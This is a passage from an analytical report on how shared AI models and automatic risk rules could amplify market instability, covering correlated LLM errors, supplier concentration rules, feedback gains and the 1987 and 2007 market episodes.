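4. B loses 4% of £50 million, or £2 million, and must sell £8 million of bonds.
5. B's sale lowers the bond by a further 3.2%, which hits A's remaining bonds as well as B's.

B's first loss equals its holding (£50 million) multiplied by the price impact per pound sold and by A's sale (£10 million). If any of the three is zero, the loss does not spread from A to B. The assessor therefore needs to know position sizes, leverage and how easily each asset sells, as well as which assets are shared. Greenwood and colleagues applied the method to the balance sheets of large European banks, which regulators had published after a 2011 stress test. Comparable data for hedge funds are rarely public.

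Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2014), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, use a harsher rule, in which a bank keeps its assets until its capital is gone and then sells everything. In their model, failures always die out when leverage is below a critical level. Above that level, under some conditions, cascades are rare but bring down most of the system when they happen. They also find that diversification can make contagion worse, because a bank that spreads its money over more assets is safer on its own but shares assets with more banks.

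How a fund chooses what to sell matters as much as what it holds. Selling in proportion to holdings is a simplifying assumption. A real fund under pressure often sells whatever it can sell fastest, which can spread losses to holders of the safest and most liquid assets, where an assessor may not be checking.

### August 2007

The best-studied case of overlapping portfolios among model-driven traders is the one Danielsson cited, in which quantitative equity funds lost money in the week of 6 August 2007. Many of these funds were market-neutral. Their models ranked shares, and the funds bought the highest-ranked and sold short roughly equal amounts of the lowest-ranked. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The effects of a general rise or fall in the market should then cancel out across the two sets of shares.

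From Tuesday 7 to Thursday 9 August, many of these funds lost heavily for no visible reason. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30% that week. The S&P 500 index of US shares rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so the losses did not show in the index on those days. It fell about 3% on the Thursday but ended the week more than 1% higher.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, did not have the funds' records, so they used a simple trading strategy as a stand-in. Each day the strategy bought the shares that had lagged the market the day before and shorted those that had beaten it, in amounts that grew with the gap. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. They took this decline as a sign of growing competition and inferred that funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns. They therefore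 gave the strategy eight dollars of positions, four long and four short, for every dollar of capital.

| Date | Return on capital of the simulated fund |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its positions through all four days would have lost about 7%, while one whose lenders or loss limits forced it to close them on the Thursday evening would have lost a quarter of its capital and missed the recovery.

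Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large market-neutral portfolio was closed in a hurry, probably by a fund with many strategies or a bank's trading desk that needed cash or had to cut its risk. To close such a portfolio, a trader sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. The sales lower the prices of shares that similar funds own, and the purchases raise the prices of shares those funds have shorted, so they lose on both sides. Because the sales and purchases are about equal, the index barely moves. The losses pushed other funds over their own limits, which then closed the same positions.

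In a 2011 follow-up, Khandani and Lo simulated five common ways of ranking shares, such as by book value or recent price gains, and added records of individual trades. They found signs that funds had been closing positions based on these rankings since July. There appeared to be one burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until about 1 p.m. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, though it made money before and after. They concluded that market makers probably began withdrawing capital on 8 August, which left less liquidity just as funds needed it.

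Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from prices and simulated funds, and they never identified the first seller. Their strongest evidence of forced selling is the Friday rebound. Prices pushed down by forced selling tend to recover when the selling stops, but a recovery within a day would have been unlikely if bad news had made the shares worth less.

An inventory of suppliers would have given little warning, because the funds had mostly built their own models. They shared published research, similar data and the same shrinking source of profit. The useful rows were holdings, leverage, lenders and risk rules. From these, a supervisor could have seen that many funds owned the same shares and shorted the same others, that the positions were large compared with daily trading, and that losses would force several funds to sell at about the same time. The supervisor could then have used the overlapping-portfolio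 calculation to roughly estimate the damage.

Nobody had those rows in 2007. Large US investment managers filed lists of their shares every quarter, up to 45 days late and without short positions, and each prime broker knew only its own clients' positions. Even a complete snapshot would have gone out of date quickly, because some of these strategies replaced much of their portfolio within days. It also would not have shown which fund would sell first or when, since losses elsewhere probably caused the selling, or that market makers would cut back their trading on the third day.

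### Shared suppliers today

AI adds a layer of suppliers that the funds of 2007 mostly did not rely on. In the 2026 UK survey, bought-in systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships in their category, and the three largest sellers of model access for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin. The equivalent figures in 2024 were 73% and 44%, according to *BoE/FCA: Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* by the law firm CMS. Like the adoption figures, these are not strictly comparable between the two surveys.

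These figures count relationships regardless of their importance, and they are consistent with a wide range of values for the Herfindahl index. With a combined share of 79%, the index would be 0.21 if three companies had equal shares and the rest were tiny, but it could be as high as 0.62 if one company dominated. A supervisor with the underlying returns could calculate the index directly and weight it by materiality.

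Many firms described their cloud relationships as both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested an exit plan. Firms can also lose access to a model for non-technical reasons. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, recalled in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that Anthropic was ordered in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models, and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Firms that had planned for the loss of any one model were barely affected, while the rest had to respond in a hurry. A trading firm's inventory should therefore record the name of the backup and what happens to open positions when the model becomes unavailable.

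Euro area evidence supports the same conclusion but is less specific to AI. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that about a fifth of cyber incidents at banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. The ECB also sees an advantage in large providers, which often have early access to the most capable AI models for cyber defence and the expertise to use them. So moving to several smaller suppliers could reduce the number of firms that fail together but make individual failures more frequent.

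### Rules for critical third parties

Both the EU and the UK now supervise some of these suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, including data services, and submit it to their supervisors. This legally required register closely resembles the inventory's first three rows. The three European Supervisory Authorities, the EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which providers are critical. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

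For each critical provider, one of the agencies acts as lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect the provider, issue recommendations and impose daily penalties if the provider refuses to cooperate. It cannot order the provider to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. A critical provider from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year if financial firms are to keep using it. These powers narrow the gap that the ESRB's advisers described when they wrote that financial authorities cannot regulate foreign AI providers.

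In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

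The second group is more closely involved in trading. BlackRock's Aladdin platform supplies investment management technology to other institutions, and Bloomberg is a major source of market data, so the two could appear in the data and risk columns of many firms' inventories. No specialist AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is among the nine. Three of the designated cloud companies sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic, so designating a company does not automatically bring its models under supervision. The law does not cap the number of designated suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, though the Treasury expects it to stay small.

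Designated suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and clients informed during major incidents. The regulators can collect information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that financial firms remain responsible for their choice of supplier and that oversight covers only the resilience of the suppliers' critical services.

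That limit matters for market stability because resilience rules address outages, cyber attacks and slow recovery. They could reduce the chance that a shared service stops, but they do not cover whether it gives good answers when it works. A provider can keep its model online all year, report every incident on time and meet its duties under both regimes while the model gives hundreds of trading firms the same wrong interpretation of a central bank statement.

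## Measuring whether models make the same errors

A dependency inventory shows which firms use the same model, but not whether two models from different companies would misread the same central bank statement. To find that out, an assessor has to give both models the same inputs and compare their mistakes. This gives an estimate of the link between firms, which was assumed in the 100-firm example.

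### Isolating the shared error

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out a procedure for LLMs that trade.

1. Give every model the same scenarios. Each one describes a share, including the gap between its price and its fundamental value, and asks how much the model would buy or sell.
2. Run each scenario several times and average the answers, because an LLM can respond differently to the same prompt.
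3. Remove the justified response to mispricing. For each model, fit a straight line that predicts the trade from the gap, and subtract the prediction from the actual trade. Ideally, fit the line on one set of scenarios and apply it to another.
4. Correlate what is left, the remainder, across scenarios for each pair of models.

Without the third step, two good models would look dangerously alike simply because both buy underpriced shares and sell overpriced ones. Suppose model A typically buys 0.5 shares for each dollar of underpricing and model B buys 0.8, with sales counted as negative trades.

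| Value minus price | A's trade | A's remainder | B's trade | B's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7 | −3 | 18 | 2 |
| $10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| −$10 | −1 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| −$20 | −12 | −2 | −17 | −1 |

The trades have a correlation of 0.93, but the remainders only 0.04. Errors this weakly correlated would largely cancel out in a market.

The second step matters because random variation between runs hides part of what two models have in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much by asking 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions, about 350 times per question. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so about 9% of the variation came from chance differences between runs. Single answers from two different models had a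 correlation of 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by 0.91 corrects for the chance variation and gives a correlation of 0.65 between the models' average errors. Direct estimates that limit the influence of extreme questions are similar, at 0.64 to 0.67.

The right figure depends on how firms use the models. If hundreds of funds run each model, chance differences between runs cancel out, so the correlation of averages applies. If each model makes one large decision, the lower single-run figure is more appropriate.

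### What more models cannot remove

Suppose each of N models has a remainder with variance s², and r is the average correlation between two of them. The variance of their average remainder is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², divided by N²:

[ N s² + N(N − 1) r s² ] / N² = (1 − r) s² / N + r s²

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, rs², is the variance floor, and it stays the same however many models join.

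Another way to express this is to ask how many independent models would have the same variance. The average of M independent models has variance s²/M, and setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

It can never exceed 1/r. Fortuna and Bertalanič trace the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to answer alike.

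Ross and colleagues found a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48.

| Models | Variance of the average | If models were independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 | 1.8 |
| Very many | 0.010 | close to 0 | 2.1 |

Going from one model to eight cuts the variance by 46%, whereas eight independent models would cut it by 88%. Ross and colleagues drew random groups of two to eight models from their panel and found that the variance closely followed the formula. This comparison mostly checks the arithmetic, because the formula is based on the correlations in the same data. It does not show that a model outside the panel would be equally correlated with those in it.

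The formula gives every model equal weight. Kohli adapts it to a market with many clients and providers of unequal size, which brings in the Herfindahl index H:

effective number = 1 / ( (1 − h) · [ r + (1 − r) H ] )

Here h is the share of the variation in trading views that comes from clients' own circumstances. With h at 0.4, r at 0.48 and the chatbot market's H of 0.66, millions of clients are equivalent to about 2.0 independent decision-makers. Splitting the market among very many small providers would raise the number only to 3.5.

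### The trading panel

The figures of 0.021 and 0.010 come from an experiment with seven LLMs. Each model answered 64 scenarios five times, giving 2,240 answers. The scenarios varied the gap between value and price, the recent price trend (momentum), volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues removed each model's response to the gap and correlated what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

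They then tested whether more capable models were more alike, using two measures of capability unrelated to finance. One was the Elo score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other was MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning. On both measures, pairs with higher average capability had more strongly correlated remainders. The regressions also included whether the two models shared a provider. The regression using Elo scores explained 47.5% of the variation in correlation between pairs, and the one using MMLU-Pro explained 58.0%. Capability was significant in both (p ≤ 0.001). Sharing a provider was not significant in either (p = 0.39 with Elo scores and 0.28 with MMLU-Pro).

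If the finding holds, firms that each upgrade to a better model could make the market riskier without any of them failing a test. But the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. If the weakest model trades almost at random, all six of its pairs would have low average capability and low correlation, and this one model could create much of the trend. Several of the models are small, and the MMLU-Pro scores listed in the paper range from 35% for a small Llama model to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The list also includes GPT-5.4-nano, which ranks second from bottom on MMLU-Pro but third from top on Elo. An assessor could test the trend by dropping one model at a time, or by shuffling the capability scores among the models and counting how often a random order produces an equally strong result.

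The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper describes a panel of seven models but lists eight, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same provider, too few to detect a moderate effect. The panel also lacks the strongest models of late 2026, so applying the trend to them is extrapolation.

The remainder is not pure error either. Analysts' views may contain real information, and it is prudent to trade less when volatility is high. Because the panel removed only the response to the gap, any sensible reactions that the models share are still in the correlation, and more capable models may simply follow such cues more consistently. Ross and colleagues accept that the remainder can include well-reasoned behaviour. Adding the other three features to the regression would show how much of the correlation remains. The straight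 line could also cause problems, because if every model stops increasing its orders once the gap passes $20, the line will mispredict all of their orders in the same places.

This objection matters less to a supervisor than to someone comparing models. When the analysts are wrong, models that all follow them push the price in the same direction, even if following them was sensible. Ross and colleagues examine that case in market simulations.

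### Larger samples from outside trading

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses far more data, though none of it comes from trading. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, using answers from two public leaderboards. The rate was 60% among 71 models on the first leaderboard, where random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on the second, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often, as did models from the same company, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, and a supplier inventory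 would list them as unrelated.

Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address a different problem, which is that accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The correction is

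similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so an observed agreement of 91% gives (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Their full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend. They also found that LLMs used as judges give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. A firm that uses one LLM to check another's trades may therefore be getting a weaker check than it thinks.

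For newer models, the best evidence comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested how well LLMs judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 comparisons. Their error correlation was 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68, because each model made only about 30 mistakes. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their error correlation was lower, at 0.20. Between a leading model and a small one, the correlation was 0.07.

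Several other papers help separate the effect of using the same model from the effect of using the same provider. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested small LLMs on factual questions and had them bet on the answers in a simulated market. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) covers reasoning problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models on general knowledge and mathematics.

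| Source | More closely related | Less closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Same model: 0.91 | Different models: 0.59 |
| Begin and colleagues | Same model: 0.68 | Different models: 0.40 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Same model: 0.68 | Different families: 0.47 |
| Chen | Same provider: 0.53 | Different providers: 0.46 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same provider: 0.40 | Different providers: 0.42 |

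Using a different model makes a clear difference, but choosing one from a different provider adds little. Ross and colleagues interpret such gaps by splitting the remainder into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all models, and random noise. Two copies of one model share the first two parts, while models from different families share only the second. Applying this split roughly to the figures from Begin and colleagues attributes 0.40 of the variance to what all the models share, 0.32 to noise, and 0.28 to the family, which is the only part that mixing families can remove.

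Nobody has established why models share errors. Overlapping training data is one possible cause. Begin and colleagues attribute the shared errors to preference training, a late stage that steers a model towards answers people like. In one family of models, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this stage. Hossain and colleagues tried a different training method on three small models and found that the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so the effect may depend on the method.

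*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the test closest to trading, compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This comparison is rough because the human forecasters answered different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone pushes all the forecast errors in the same direction.

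### When every model fails at once

An average correlation can understate the risk of the most dangerous days, when all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of zero. If the models are independent, all three are wrong together on one question in eight. But suppose there are four equally common types of question: one that all three models get wrong, and three that only one model gets wrong, with a different model for each type. Each model is still wrong half the time and every pair still has a correlation of zero, but all three are now wrong together on one question in four.

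Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Chen also found that all 67 models in an enlarged panel failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlation between the models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.53. As in the 100-firm example, this understates the underlying link, which was 0.78. With that link, the kind of formula used in the example predicts that all the models will fail on only 2.1% of problems. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, so the earlier table could underestimate the number of harmful days.

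With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. Still, a supervisor who has each model's results can count joint failures, weighted by the money that follows each model, instead of inferring them from an average.

### Studies that find diversity

Other recent studies find larger differences between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares ten models on 62 tasks. The average correlation in how far responses drifted was 0.90 within one group of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. The two papers may have used different model versions, but the contrast suggests that error correlation depends heavily on the task. *The Interaction Tax*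 (2026) reports low or negative correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini on three of four optimisation tasks, and correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 on the fourth. However, it compares scores across random seeds, which is weak evidence of whether the models would misread the same news.

Models also behave differently from one another in trading experiments. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 LLMs in a laboratory market where traders forecast the price of an asset with a known fundamental value. Some models kept the price near that value, while others produced bubbles that pushed it to more than five times the fundamental value. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds substantial differences between model families, and between buyers and sellers, in simulated auctions. In *TrustTrade* (2026), even trading agents built on the same model,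 GPT-4o-mini, often made different decisions under identical market conditions.

These results are consistent with the evidence of shared errors. If one model's trades are always twice the size of another's, the two will earn and lose different amounts, but their remainders will be perfectly correlated. Using a variety of models does not guarantee stability either. When Saxena and colleagues mixed different LLMs in one market, prices in identical set-ups sometimes settled at fundamental value and sometimes formed repeated bubbles. Assessors should run the correlation test on the tasks, prompts and data that trading firms actually use, and repeat it when a provider updates its model.

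### When a better shared model lowers quality

The concern so far has been that shared errors might cause a market to fail. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, choosing in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. Welfare is the total quality of the two people hired.

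The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Independence therefore helps the firm that hires second, because it can often hire the first choice from its own ranking, whereas it always gets the second choice if it shares its rival's ranking. The other condition is that the second firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

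Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever its rival does, even though welfare would be higher if both kept their human evaluators. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where that firm is indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each gets the same payoff as it would by using a human evaluator while its rival used the algorithm. By the second condition, that payoff is lower than the one it would get if both firms used humans. A very slight further improvement makes each firm strictly prefer the algorithm, but still leaves both worse off than if they had both kept their human evaluators.

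The loss occurs only when the algorithm is somewhat better than the humans, since a nearly perfect algorithm benefits everyone. It can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one example with three candidates, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real LLMs and human ratings of the candidates. Among the markets where firms used LLMs, firms hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired best with the latest model from each of several companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

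Funds searching for underpriced shares are in a similar position to these firms, because the first fund's purchases raise the price and leave less profit for the next. The theorem therefore helps explain why sensible funds might all choose the same model. However, it doesn't include prices or borrowing, so it cannot be used to estimate how far a market would fall. Error correlation alone also predicts this poorly. When Kohli tried to forecast market-wide selling in simulated economies, the correlation between agents' views explained only 12% of the variation, while an index built from trading flows, returns and price impact explained 56%.

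## Calculating how trades feed back through prices

A shared mistake does not move a price until somebody trades on it. If 50 firms use LLMs only to write summaries for analysts, and the LLMs all misread the same central bank statement, the price may not change. Correlated orders can also cancel out across the market. If every model rates banks above retailers, the firms sell retailers and buy banks, and the index hardly moves. The whole market falls only if many firms are net sellers at once. The most dependable cause of such selling is a risk rule that makes a firm sell after a loss, whatever value its model puts on the assets.

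To calculate the damage, an assessor needs to know how much each firm sells when the price falls by a given amount, and how far those sales push the price down.

### Rules that sell after a loss

Take a fund with assets of £100 million and capital of £10 million, so that its leverage is ten. If the assets lose 1%, the capital falls to £9 million, which supports only £90 million of assets at that leverage, so the fund must sell £9 million of the £99 million it has left. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at L sells

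(L − 1) × loss

which is why the earlier funds with leverage of five had to sell four times what they lost.

A volatility target produces the same kind of selling without any debt. The fund holds a share of its money in risky assets equal to its target volatility divided by its current estimate of volatility, up to 100%. A common way to update the estimate each day is

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

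Suppose the target and estimated volatility are both 1% a day, and the market falls 3%. The variance rises from 1 to 0.94 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, and its square root, the new volatility estimate, is 1.22%. The fund cuts its risky share to 1/1.22, or 82%. Its £100 million is now worth £97 million, so it sells about £17 million. After a 1% fall it would have sold nothing, because the variance would have stayed at 0.94 + 0.06 = 1. A 3% rise would also have made it sell, because the formula squares the return.

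Banks often combine the two rules. A Value-at-Risk limit caps the amount a bank could lose with a given small probability, and it allows less leverage when volatility is high. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014) describes the resulting loop, in which a shock raises volatility, the limit tightens, banks sell because that is quicker than raising capital, and the price falls again. Reversing the rule can also create a loop. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) notes that an investor who buys when volatility rises can push up both prices and volatility, which raises the investor's leverage target and leads to more buying.

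Drawdown rules depend on the loss since the last peak. An account might sell nothing until it has lost 15%, then sell half its holdings at once.

| Rule, for a fund with assets of £100 million | Sale after a 1% fall | After a 3% fall | After a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage of ten | £9m | £27m | £45m |
| Leverage of ten, reduced as volatility rises | £9m | £39m | £63m |
| Volatility target, no debt | none | £17m | £34m |
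| Halve holdings after a 15% loss | none | none | none |

An assessor who watched these funds through a month of 1% moves would learn nothing about the last two.

### The feedback gain

Suppose bad news lowers a price by 3%. The funds sell, and their sales lower it by a further k × 3%. That fall triggers more sales, which take off another k² × 3%, and so on. Here k is the feedback gain, the further price fall that one round of automatic selling causes for each unit of price fall. Let S be the total fall as a multiple of the first. Everything after the first fall repeats the whole sequence on a scale of k, so S = 1 + kS, and therefore

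total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, the falls are 3%, 1.5%, 0.75% and so on, for a total of 6%. With k at 0.8, the total is 15%. Once k reaches 1, the falls stop shrinking, and the selling ends only when the funds run out of assets, the exchange halts trading or other investors step in to buy.

The gain is the product of three quantities:

k = share of the market the funds hold × sales per unit of price fall × price impact of those sales

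If funds with leverage of ten hold 2% of a market, a 1% price fall leads them to sell 9% of their holdings, or 0.18% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 2.5%, their sales lower it by a further 0.45%. The gain is therefore 0.45, and an initial fall of 3% grows to 5.5%. If the funds' share of the market rises to 4%, the gain is 0.9 and the same initial fall grows to 30%. The gain reaches 1 at a share of about 4.4%.

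The formula is therefore hard to use near the dangerous range. A supervisor who estimates k at 0.8, give or take 0.1, can say only that a 3% shock will grow to between 10% and 30%. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. In the model of *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009), funds below their leverage limit buy when the price falls, because the asset has become cheap, and this dampens volatility. When they hit the limit, they have to sell into the fall, which amplifies it. Data from ordinary months would show these funds steadying the market, with a negative k. If k were −0.5, for example, a 3% shock would shrink to 2%.

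### How order size moves the price

The calculation so far assumed that twice the sales cause twice the fall. Measurements of large orders show a different pattern, which traders call the square-root law. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) writes it as

price impact = Y · σ · √(Q / V)

where Q is the size of the order, V the volume the market trades in a day, σ the daily volatility, and Y a constant not far from 1. With volatility at 2% and Y at 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and one four times as large moves it by 0.4%.

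Researchers have long argued over whether the exponent is exactly one half in every market. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), a complete survey of the Tokyo stock exchange, supports one half with high precision. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) finds the same exponent for Apple shares. The constant Y is less settled. For Apple, it is about 0.7, or about 0.34 after a correction for how the study reconstructed large orders from anonymous trades. Applying the correction roughly halves the predicted impact of any sale.

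*Co-impact* (2018) finds that the square-root law applies to the combined order of everyone trading in the same direction, so the assessor has to add those orders together before applying it. If ten funds each sell 1% of the day's volume, each faces a price fall of 0.63% instead of the 0.2% in its backtest.

The square root restrains a spiral because each further sale moves the price by less than the one before. Suppose volatility is 2%, Y is 1, and funds sell a quarter of a normal day's volume for every 1% that the price falls. After a total fall of x%, their sales have lowered the price by 2 × √(0.25x), or √x, percentage points. A shock of 3% therefore settles where

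x = 3 + √x

which gives a total fall of 5.3%. The gain is 0.29 at the start and 0.22 by the end. An equation of this kind always has a finite answer, however strongly the funds react, whereas proportional impact has none once k reaches 1.

Thinning liquidity has the opposite effect and makes the fall larger. Market makers quote smaller amounts when prices are volatile, which the law captures through σ. If volatility doubles to 4%, the equation becomes x = 3 + 2√x and the total fall is 9%. Selling also raises volatility, so selling and volatility reinforce each other. Kohli tested this in the simulation of AI investment advice by making market makers retreat further as volatility rose. In the harshest version, one of three simulated markets collapsed and its price deviations grew without limit, even though impact followed the square root.

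The law may also be unreliable in a crash. *Co-impact* finds that it holds relatively well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. The funds in the example would have sold more than a full day's volume, so an assessor who applies the formula to those sales is extrapolating.

### October 1987

The clearest historical case of selling by formula is the crash of 19 October 1987. The official account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which had access to records of individual trades.

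Many pension funds had bought portfolio insurance, a computer-based strategy that moved money out of shares as prices fell and back in as they rose. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. By October the strategy covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year but only about 2% of the US stock market. The insurance had also encouraged funds to hold more shares, because their managers expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell.

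The first fall had ordinary causes. On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion worse than traders expected, and members of Congress filed a bill that would have removed tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. By then the formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one client was told by its adviser to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

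The expectation of automatic sales was enough to make some hedge funds, pension funds and investment banks sell ahead of the insurers, planning to buy back at lower prices. The gain formula leaves out this behaviour because it covers only sales that follow a fall in prices.

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of about $4 billion of shares through index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. That was more than 40% of futures volume, excluding market makers on the trading floor. They sold nearly $2 billion more in the stock market itself. One institution sold 13 baskets of shares worth almost $100 million each. Arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. After 2 p.m., delays in the New York exchange's automated order system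 made these trades difficult, and some arbitrage traders stopped buying futures. The futures then fell far below the shares, and the gap discouraged other investors from buying shares.

Even then the insurers had sold far less than their formulas called for, which was $20 billion to $30 billion over a few days. That was less than 1% of the value of US shares but more than the New York Stock Exchange had ever traded in a day. Each client's plan depended on being able to sell at close to the current price. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms called this an "illusion of liquidity" because the market could handle limited sales, but not everyone's at once.

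It is harder to say how much of the fall the formulas caused. The insurers sold roughly $6 billion, compared with about $41 billion of shares and futures traded that day, and a few mutual funds also sold heavily to repay departing customers. Share prices in London were already down 10% by midday, before New York opened. Some of the remaining sellers were reacting to the insurers and some to the news, and the trading records do not separate them. To calculate k from that Monday, an assessor would need to know how far prices would have fallen without the insurers' sales.

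### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the rule that drove the selling did not depend on price. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

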